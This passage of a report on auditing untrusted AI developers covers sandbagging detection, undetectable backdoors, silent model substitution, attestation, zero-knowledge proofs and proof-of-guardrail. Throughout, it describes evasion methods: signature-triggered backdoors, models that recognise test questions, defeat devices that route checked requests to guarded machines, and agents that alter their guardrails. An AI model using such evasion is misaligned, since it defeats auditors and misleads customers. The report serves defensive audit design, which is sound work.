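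An auditor who saw only the decisions stayed at about 0.5, however much data and compute it had. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, for a total of about 0.7. More data hardly helped beyond roughly 100 queries per model. Canaries would have helped without any of this access, but the auditor in this task had no canaries.

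Data was a better substitute for access when the task was to detect lies by large language models. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average. For measuring a fairness gap, which depends only on the model's decisions, more queries and a larger probe helped much more than access.

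An auditor could use such results in negotiations, for example by accepting one hidden layer instead of the full weights. But the results are less reliable against a hostile developer. A probe that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on averaged 0.67 on other kinds, and for two of the models it did no better than guessing on one of those kinds. A hostile developer chooses how its model misleads, and the auditor may have no examples of that behaviour to train a probe on. The simulated developer always handed over genuine activations, although sometimes for the wrong input. A real developer could invent activations unless the auditor runs the model.

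Goyal and colleagues caution that three tasks can't represent all audits. The classifiers in the manipulation task were tiny, with five numbers as input. A better detection method might also achieve more with the same resources.

### What no practical inspection can find

Even an auditor with the weights may be unable to find what a developer has hidden in them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan classifier, and the firm plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. The key holder could then get a loan approved by altering the last few digits of the amount requested.

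The dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can change any input x into a very similar input x′ that flips the classifier's decision, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. Essentially any inspection an auditor could carry out meets this definition.

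The first construction works on any classifier and defeats an auditor who can only send queries. It relies on a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. An auditor would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and standard cryptography makes forgery infeasible, even for an auditor who has collected some signed inputs. An auditor who can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

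The second construction also defeats an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. It covers only specific training methods for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a chatbot.

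In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result to some networks with many layers. If the first layer compresses the input strongly enough, no test can detect the backdoor much better than guessing, even with unlimited computing time. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, but developers don't build chatbots this way. The backdoors let the trainer find pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, but they don't hide a skill. Bogdanov and colleagues note that researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but that these remain far from practical. They also point out that one of the 2022 constructions gave the key holder no real advantage, because others could find equally damaging inputs without the key.

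These results rule out any general guarantee, based on questions alone, that an untrusted developer's model has no backdoor. The same reasoning applies to sandbagging. A developer could use a weak model to answer ordinary questions and a strong one to answer only those with a valid signature, and no practical amount of questioning would reveal the strong one. The limit is much narrower for auditors who have the weights. Nobody has shown that a developer can hide a chatbot's skills from every practical inspection of its weights, and in the auditing game, fine-tuning on one correct example was enough to reveal them. Fine-tuning may not always work, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

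Some backdoors can't have this cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, the auditor's copy can learn it from similar ones. An auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the rule for recognising the trigger. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. This is useful against an outsider who slips bad data into an honest developer's training set, but much less useful against a hostile developer, who can alter the weights directly and won't supply examples of the trigger.

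An auditor can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong. To calculate 17 + 25, you pick a random number, say 6, and ask the program for 17 + 6, then 25 − 6, then 23 + 19. A program rigged to get 17 + 25 wrong will almost never receive that sum. You repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, and no such rule is known for a chatbot's answers.

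### Choosing which access to ask for

Developers have reasonable objections to deeper access, and a hostile developer can use the same objections as an excuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections and possible safeguards. The table combines this review with the evidence above.

| Access | What it can reveal | What developers object to | Possible safeguard |
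|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Harmful answers and obvious weaknesses, but not a well-hidden ability | Outsiders can use the answers to copy the model's behaviour. | Temporary accounts that expire after the audit |
| Internal activations | Swapped responses and some signs of deception | An auditor could work out the model's design, or even parts of its weights. | An interface that returns measurements while the weights stay on the developer's servers |
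| Permission to fine-tune | Abilities that the model doesn't normally show | The auditor creates a more dangerous model and learns ways around the safeguards. | Training on the developer's premises, with a log of every step |
| Training records | What the model learned, and how the developer changed it | Competitors could copy the data and methods. | A supervised reading room and a confidentiality agreement |

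Charnock and colleagues group access into three levels, from queries with minimal information to full access with comprehensive records. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a step change in capabilities. They also count time as part of access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. The blue team missed Oak largely because it had too little time, even though it had the weights.

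Secure on-site access removes most objections about leaks, because the weights and records never leave the building, but the developer can still control what the auditor sees. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could investigate only seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. An auditor facing a hostile developer should insist on running its own software directly on the weights. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, could let the auditor do this without copying the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for large models.

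Some developers have begun to offer evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, including while models are being trained. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

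An auditor who suspects sandbagging and can get only one kind of access beyond queries should ask for permission to fine-tune the model. Access to activations is a useful second choice, mainly for deciding which tests to examine more closely.

Training records are the best evidence of why a model underperforms. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Records can't expose every backdoor, because a trainer can plant one by tampering with the random numbers used in training, without changing the data or algorithm. To prevent that, the auditor would have to supply the random numbers or verify their origin. But a developer that trains a strong model to imitate a weaker one has to collect the weaker model's answers and pay for the training run.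 It may be unable to hide both from an auditor who can compare the records with its computing bills.

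## Tying the tested model to the one in service

An audit is useful to customers only if the model that answers them is the one the auditor tested. A hostile developer might swap or retrain the model after the audit, and honest developers also update their systems often, so customers may be relying on test results for a system that is no longer running.

### Silent updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the developer doesn't disclose. A developer can alter the answers without changing the model itself, by loosening a guardrail, sending some questions to a smaller model, or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions it adds to every conversation).

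Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that let customers' software query their models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They scored each on up to 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary API access. They then tried to link each company's latest safety evaluation to the model in service, but could not establish a complete link for any of the nine.

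| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| The exact name of the tested version, which customers can also use | 1, in part |
| A way to match a reply to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but customers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to fully linking the tested model to the one in service. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions. Outsiders still have only Anthropic's word that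 the version in service is the same.

These results show that outsiders can't check for substitution, not that any of the nine companies has substituted a model. One of the two researchers did all the scoring, and the other then checked it against the evidence.

Hosts can offer fixed versions of a model. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This system works well with an honest host, but customers see only the hash that the host reports, so they can't tell whether a hostile host used a different file to produce an answer.

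Abraham and Bucknall make two proposals. Laws now often require disclosure or a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change, without clearly defining either word. They would replace those words with three triggers:

- A change that moves benchmark scores or refusal rates past a set threshold, or adds a dangerous capability, would require a full new evaluation.
- A measurable shift in the answers to a large set of prompts would require the developer to update its documentation.
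- Any change to a component such as the system prompt, a guardrail or the routing of questions would require the developer to log and disclose it within a fixed period.

A hostile developer could keep the model's answers to known prompts stable while changing its other answers, so the prompts would have to be private or change regularly. The developer could also fail to report a changed component. A duty to report changes would still be useful, because hiding one would then be a violation in itself.

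The other proposal is a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith and in the public interest. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such terms, and press reports named benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that testers might have to notify the developer to qualify for protection. If notice is required, it should come only after the test.

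### What a certificate refers to

In ordinary software, a security warning names the affected versions, so anyone can tell whether it applies to their copy. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a safety certificate for an AI system must also refer to something stable. A hosted model's public name isn't enough, because it only directs requests to a service whose parts keep changing. They call a safety claim "bound" if the name leads to the same configuration at every time and place where people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can tell whether that system is still in use.

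Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A regulator in that position can test the current Grok but can't establish what changed or whether an earlier finding still applies.

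Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed identifier they found, a code called a system fingerprint that OpenAI's older API returned with each reply. The code was supposed to identify the configuration that produced the reply. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt repeatedly under six model names and collected 69,600 codes. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. The models may not have changed that often, because OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the code covers, and a switch to different hardware might be enough to alter it. But an auditor can't use such a code to confirm that the audited system is still running.

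### Detecting a substitute from its answers

An auditor can compare a service's answers with those of the advertised model without the developer's cooperation. Several researchers have measured how well this works.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways a provider might avoid detection. It could serve a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight with less precision and so costs less to run. It could send only some requests to a substitute, use the real model only for prompts that look like tests, or withhold technical data that auditors need.

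Most tests failed to detect even plain compression. Trained classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work, but they did no better than guessing when telling a model from its compressed copy. Asking the model for its name was useless, because copies give the same name and a provider can tell any model to give a false one. Compression hardly changed exam scores either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.

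A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on a larger model, as long as every answer came from the compressed copy. When only 20% of the answers came from it, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. The strongest evidence came from log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each word, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not share them.

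Partial substitution is hard to detect because most of the sample is genuine. If a provider diverts 5% of requests to another model, an auditor who sends 100 requests will get about five answers from that model without knowing which five. Some of those will look like answers the real model could have given, and some of the genuine answers will look odd.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts odd answers instead of comparing averages. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. It then corrects for anything that shifts the whole batch, such as a setting that makes all answers more varied, counts the answers that are still very surprising, and compares that count with what an honest provider might produce.

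In one experiment, the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and the requests resembled ordinary use. The auditor flagged a provider only if more than five of 200 answers were odd, because an honest provider could plausibly produce five. If a provider diverted 5% of requests to another model, about ten of the 200 answers would come from that model, and roughly half of those would have to look odd for the auditor to flag the provider. The table shows how often the auditor caught the provider.

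| Substitute | Requests diverted | Caught with 100 requests | With 200 | With 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release of the same model | 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| Previous release of the same model | 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Previous release of the same model | 25% | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| Another company's model | 5% | 73% | 94% | 100% |
| Another company's model | 10% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
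| Another company's model | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. The one serious weakness was that the auditor caught the previous release at most 7% of the time in this experiment when the developer's own platform served it, whatever the diversion rate and sample size.

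The simulated provider also diverted requests at random, which a hostile developer has no reason to do. The advice company could divert only questions about its high-fee funds. An auditor who asked about anything else would not detect the diversion, however many questions they sent.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

Providers often have good reasons to compress a model, add a system prompt or adjust default settings. Even identical models can give different answers on different machines. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random variation switched off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. An auditor who treats every difference as a substitution will accuse honest providers.

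If an honest provider compresses its model, a larger sample makes the provider more likely to fail a test that checks only whether the service is identical to one reference copy. In a small sample, chance differences between answers hide the slight effect of compression. A large enough sample reveals it, and the provider will then almost always fail.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured how often audits falsely accuse honest services that sell AI coding agents. When they compared honest services with a single reference configuration, they falsely accused 24% on average after a small audit and 37% after one four times as large. Errors were especially large when a service had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and three of the six existing methods they tried rejected every audit of honest services that had done this.

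Their solution is to list all the authorised configurations before the audit and accuse the provider only if none of them explains the evidence. For one model, this cut false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. Across 18 combinations of model, software and tasks, the method caught an average of 97% of substitutes at a false-accusation rate of 1%. The ordinary setting is meant to keep that rate to 5% or less. It reached 7.1% in one combination, but there were too few audits to show that the true rate was above 5%.

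Whether a compressed copy of a model counts as a substitute depends on what the provider has promised. Lu and colleagues authorised official copies that store each weight in 8 bits, but treated 4-bit copies as substitutes. A buyer should specify in the contract how much compression is allowed, because otherwise the provider can describe almost any cheaper copy as routine engineering.

The method is weaker against a provider that knows about it. When providers diverted 25% to 30% of their traffic, one round of testing caught between 71% and 100% of them, depending on the model. Some of the evidence comes from short standalone questions that a provider might recognise. When the simulated provider answered half of those with the advertised model, detection of a 4-bit copy fell to 15%. The method also missed some models that Lu and colleagues made by blending the advertised model with a closely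 related one.

Outside tests have a more basic problem when the developer is the suspect. Mei and colleagues' test requires the advertised model's weights, which most leading developers don't release. For closed models, Lu and colleagues take their reference answers from the developer's official service. That can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that has changed the official service too. An auditor of such a developer has to collect reference answers while it still has access to the model it is certifying, and keep the questions secret.

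### How attestation works

Attestation identifies the software directly instead of inferring it from answers. The developer runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer meant to prevent even the computer's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. The hardware then issues a signed statement of what is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains most of the process.

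1. The hardware measures the code. As the TEE starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the program and the software it runs on.
2. The hardware signs the hashes, using a secret key that the operator can't extract.
3. The signature also binds the statement to data. The program can include hashes of the model's weights, the customer's question and the answer in the text that the hardware signs.
4. The customer or auditor verifies the statement. They check the signature against the hardware maker's public key, then compare the hashes with those recorded at the audit.

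The third step is needed to detect substitution. The program in the TEE is often a general loader that can run many models, and its hash is the same whichever one it loads. A statement covering only the loader would therefore be valid for any of them.

The fourth step is harder than it looks because a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. The developer has to publish the source code, and other people have to confirm that it produces the program with that hash. They can do this if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always yields an identical file. If nobody else can build the program, the developer can add functions that aren't in the published code. Even with a reproducible build, attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's TEEs, points out.

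Attestation can also fail if the verifier accepts a statement from a TEE in debugging mode, which lets the operator watch the program run, or from an old version with a known flaw. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge statements. If the model runs on a graphics processor, the protection must extend to that processor.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes practical attacks that researchers published in 2025 on attestation hardware. These attacks require physical access to the machine, and its owner may be the adversary. A suspected developer should therefore not house the machines that produce its attestations. A guarded data centre owned by someone else is a better choice, provided that its owner gains nothing from the deception. Ristea and Mavroudis likewise warn that attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

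### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run both the audit and the later service inside TEEs, so that signed statements connect the two. They set six security goals:

1. Outsiders can verify which model the auditor tested.
2. They can verify which version of the test the auditor ran.
3. The model's weights stay secret from the auditor, and the test questions stay secret from the developer.
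4. The hashes of the software, model and test are public, along with instructions for rebuilding the software.
5. The TEE keeps nothing from one session to the next.
6. Customers can verify that a reply came from the audited model.

For the audit, the developer loads its encrypted model into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that contains the hashes of the model and the test. When the model goes into service, another TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the audit score.

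The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on Amazon's TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight to make it fit. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much, and the prototype handled fewer than two tokens a second.

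A little under half of that extra cost came from using ordinary processors, on which the same job cost $2.61 without any protection. Running it in a TEE then roughly doubled the price. Some newer graphics processors have their own TEEs, which add much less overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a similar small model on one such processor, and its output fell by less than 3% when it served 64 requests at once. The largest models need many processors working together, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that the protection did not yet extend across several of them.

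An optional step lets the developer have a compressed copy audited and then serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy came from the original. That statement doesn't establish that the two behave alike, and the difference in the prototype's scores is a reason to doubt that they do. An auditor facing a hostile developer should insist that the audited and served models have the same hash.

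Identical hashes don't guarantee identical behaviour. A model that has learned to recognise test questions can behave differently in the audit and in service even though the file is the same, so the test still needs to be just as hard to recognise. The customer also needs software from somebody other than the advice company to check the signatures, because the company's own app can display a green tick whatever the statement contains.

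### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced a particular answer from a particular question. The proof breaks the model's calculation into a huge number of simple equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them without seeing the weights. A developer that used other weights would have almost no chance of passing.

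The difficulty has always been the time it takes to compute a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. On ordinary processors, proofs are slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large took almost nine minutes with a text of only 16 tokens.

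Two recent systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve. FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, whose public version ranked far below Meta's special variant on LMArena.

| System | Model size | Time to prove, on one graphics processor | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
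| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but normally proves only one token of a reply. It can check every token, but only against a looser standard. This account of FlashProve comes from Solberg, whose company developed Sable, a competing system.

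Both systems produce proofs about a modified model that calculates only in whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. In one test of Sable, the modified model's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The auditor therefore has to test the whole-number version, and the developer has to serve that version to customers, or else the proof concerns a model that nobody has audited.

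TEEs need far less computation than proofs to check every reply, but an auditor can use proofs for spot checks. Suppose the advice company has to sign each reply it sends, and an auditor later picks 100 of them at random and demands proof that the tested model produced each one. If 5% of all replies came from another model, the chance that the 100 include at least one of these is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The company can't provide a proof for that reply unless the tested model would have given the same answer. With 100 requests at the same diversion rate, Mei and colleagues caught the previous release only 13% of the time.

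At Sable's price, 100 proofs of full-length replies would cost $6.40. But if only one reply in 1,000 came from another model, an auditor who chose 100 replies at random would have less than a 10% chance of picking one. The auditor should therefore take most of the sample from the conversations in which the company gains most by cheating, such as those that ended with a customer buying a high-fee fund.

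## Proving that the declared guardrail ran

Attestation can also show that a particular guardrail checked a particular reply. This is useful when nobody has audited the developer's model, as long as the developer uses a public guardrail that others can examine. Jin and colleagues built a system that does this, called proof-of-guardrail.

### A private agent behind a public guardrail

The developer wants to keep its agent secret because competitors could copy the system prompt and other settings. It claims to run a public guardrail, but the user can't see either program running. On their project page, Jin and colleagues give the fictional example of ALICE Finance Copilot, whose developer advertises fact-checked, unbiased answers. The developer has switched off the fact-checking and added a hidden prompt that makes the agent promote the company's own stock, with exaggerated forecasts if necessary.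 Customers see the advertisement and a confident recommendation to buy, but they can't see these changes.

Proof-of-guardrail works in four steps:

1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings inside an open-source wrapper and loads the wrapper into a TEE. The hardware calculates a measurement m, which is a hash of the wrapper.
2. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent as a secret input.
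3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers through the guardrail.
4. For each question x and reply r, the TEE signs a statement that contains m and a commitment d = Hash(x, r).

Jin and colleagues built a prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. The agent could reach a language model only through a relay inside the TEE. The relay applied the guardrail to everything that passed through it, so the guardrail ran without the agent having to call it.

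The hardware measures the wrapper before the agent is loaded, so m does not depend on which agent the developer uses. This lets an honest developer improve its agent without seeking new approval, but it also lets a hostile one replace a cautious agent with a pushy one and still produce valid proofs.

### What the user has to check

Jin and colleagues ask the user to check three things:

1. **Signature.** It must lead back to the root certificate of the company that runs the TEE platform. The user should get that certificate from a trusted source, not from the developer.
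2. **Measurement.** It must match the wrapper's published source code.
3. **Commitment.** The user hashes the question and reply and compares the result with d.

The second check is the hardest. The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which report separate measurements for the whole program image, the operating system's core and start-up code, and the application. The demonstration's instructions call for comparing only the application's measurement. A developer could change the operating system without changing that measurement, so a checker should compare all three, as Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) recommends. If the measurements are all zeros, the enclave is running in debug mode and the proof is worthless, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*.

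The user also needs to know the correct measurement. The project page lets users calculate it from a program image that the developer has released. If the developer may be hostile, someone independent has to rebuild the image from source, which can be laborious. Trail of Bits looked in three places for copies of two start-up programs that AWS supplies, and found different hashes in each. This doesn't show tampering, but a checker would have to explain the differences or trust AWS.

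Somebody also has to read the source code and confirm that the wrapper sends everything through the guardrail and blocks a reply if the guardrail fails to respond. Few customers will do any of this. An independent body could do it once and publish a list of approved measurements, and software on the customer's phone could then check each reply against the list.

### What the tests measured

Jin and colleagues tried the prototype with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 screens text for harmful content, and Loki looks up factual claims on the web. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply shown to the user in another 100, and verification caught every attempt.

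These trials show that the prototype connects its hashes and signatures correctly. Hashes and signatures are designed to expose these changes, so a failure would have meant a programming error. The trials don't show how often the prototype would catch a resourceful developer, who would leave the signed parts alone and look for something the signature doesn't cover.

The prototype was slower than the same system without a TEE, mainly because of extra encryption and network relays.

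| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Writing the reply, in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 28% |
| Writing the reply, in the Loki test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Producing a proof took about another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took about 5. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests. A customer would wait about 23 seconds for a fact-checked answer instead of 18, and Loki accounts for most of that time with or without a TEE.

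The TEE needs a machine with enough memory to hold the whole system, which costs $0.192 an hour. A small ordinary server that could run the agent costs $0.0104 an hour. The TEE machine costs about 18 times as much, but the monthly bill is still only about $140 instead of $8, which a company that earns commissions on investment funds should be able to afford.

### Trust in the cloud provider

AWS owns both the machines and the key that signs the statements, so a user has to trust it completely, as Trail of Bits points out. That trust is reasonable for the advice company's customers, since AWS gains nothing from sales of high-fee funds, but much less so when the cloud provider is also the developer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer their own services for running agents.

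An untrusted developer should use hardware whose signing key belongs to a separate chip maker, such as Intel. The machine's owner would then have to attack the chip physically to sign a false statement. But Intel's signature doesn't reveal where the chip is, so the developer could run the chip in its own building, where such attacks are easiest.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) close this gap by adding evidence from the data centre's operator and tying both pieces of evidence to the same physical machine. The developer would then need the operator's help to attack the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues assume that an operator would protect its reputation by refusing. They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors.

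### Guardrails that call an outside service

In the prototype, the guardrail model, Llama Guard, ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper sent text to it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict and acted on the one it received, but not that the verdict came from Llama Guard. A developer who controlled the outside service could approve every answer and still produce valid proofs. The public code shows which service the wrapper contacts, and the wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine server. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust that server.

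The remedy is to run the guardrail model inside a TEE and include a hash of its weights in the measurement. The prototype for attestable audits showed that Nitro Enclaves are too slow for this, so the developer would need a GPU with its own TEE. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software settings. A developer that objects to using a TEE because it slows the service by a third may therefore have configured it badly.

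A fact checker can't run entirely inside a TEE, because it has to search the web. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares two ways to prove what an outside service returned. The wrapper can send the request through a relay in a TEE, which adds almost no overhead but requires trust in the hardware maker. Or it can use a "web proof", in which an independent notary vouches for the record of an encrypted connection. This has an overhead of about two to five times and requires trust in the notary. Either method shows that the named service sent the result, but the result could still be wrong.

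### Keeping the agent away from the guardrail

The secret agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If the agent can run commands there, it could alter the guardrail after the hardware has measured the wrapper, and later proofs would still contain the approved measurement. Jin's *ClawGuard*, a post introducing the prototype, assumes that the agent can't run arbitrary commands inside the enclave and lists stronger limits as future work.

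Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper should accept only text prompts from the developer, not executable code. This helps, but it isn't enough for an agent like OpenClaw, which can write and run its own programs, because the developer could prompt it to write a harmful one. The wrapper also has to restrict the agent's tools or run them on a separate machine.

Hardware can enforce the separation more reliably. Some AMD processors let programs inside a single TEE run at different privilege levels. Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues, runs agents at the lowest level and its rule-enforcing software at a higher one, so the hardware stops an agent from changing the rules. Bodea and colleagues designed it mainly to protect agents from dishonest cloud operators, but the same separation protects a guardrail from a dishonest developer's agent. The developer could then supply its own code,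 which the prompt-only rule would forbid.

### Replies without their questions

The full design commits to both the question and the reply, but the Telegram demonstration commits only to the reply. Suppose a customer of the advice company asks whether to put emergency savings in an ordinary bank account, and the agent replies "Yes, that suits your situation." The company could then show that reply and its valid proof to another customer who asked about a high-fee fund.

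Including the question in the hash prevents this. But advice often depends on what the customer said earlier, so the hash should cover the whole conversation that the guardrail saw. The customer's phone should also send a new random number with each question and check that the number appears in the signed statement, so the company can't reuse an old proof. AWS's attestation format already has a field for this number, as AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains.

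The same format can carry a public key, which the phone can use to encrypt the question so that only the enclave can read it. The company's software, which relays messages between the phone and the enclave, then can't rewrite the question. Jin and colleagues didn't design for this because they assumed the developer would normally handle the messages. *ClawGuard* lists end-to-end encryption as future work.

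### Customers who never ask for proof

In the demonstration, the agent can offer a summary of the proof unprompted when a question seems important, but the customer must type a command to get the full proof. In the published example, the customer asks for proof in the same message as the question. A hostile developer could send messages like that to the protected machine and all others to a copy of the agent with no guardrail. The system would then be a defeat device that uses the request for proof to detect when it is being checked, and every proof that anyone inspected would be genuine.

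The developer should therefore attach a proof to every reply, and the customer's independently supplied software should block any reply without one. Each proof takes about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to do this for every reply.

### Traffic that avoids the protected machine

A developer can also influence customers without using the chat, for example by sending emails and phone alerts or placing orders on their behalf. If these don't pass through the enclave, proofs about the enclave don't cover them.

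*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) studies a more general version of this problem, in which an agent's record leaves out some of its actions. It shows that the record will be complete if the component that carries out approved actions is the only one with the credentials to act. If another program also had the password to a customer's brokerage account, for example, it could trade without leaving an entry. The preliminary prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and rejected simulated attempts to bypass the checks. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the credentials are controlled.

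Cloud providers already offer a way to enforce such control. AWS's key-management service, for example, can refuse to decrypt data unless the request comes from an enclave with an approved measurement. No other program can then use a credential encrypted this way. This works against a hostile developer only if someone else issues the credential and writes the access policy. A developer that had the credential beforehand could have kept a copy, and one that controls the policy could approve a wrapper with no guardrail.

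### The advice agent with these changes

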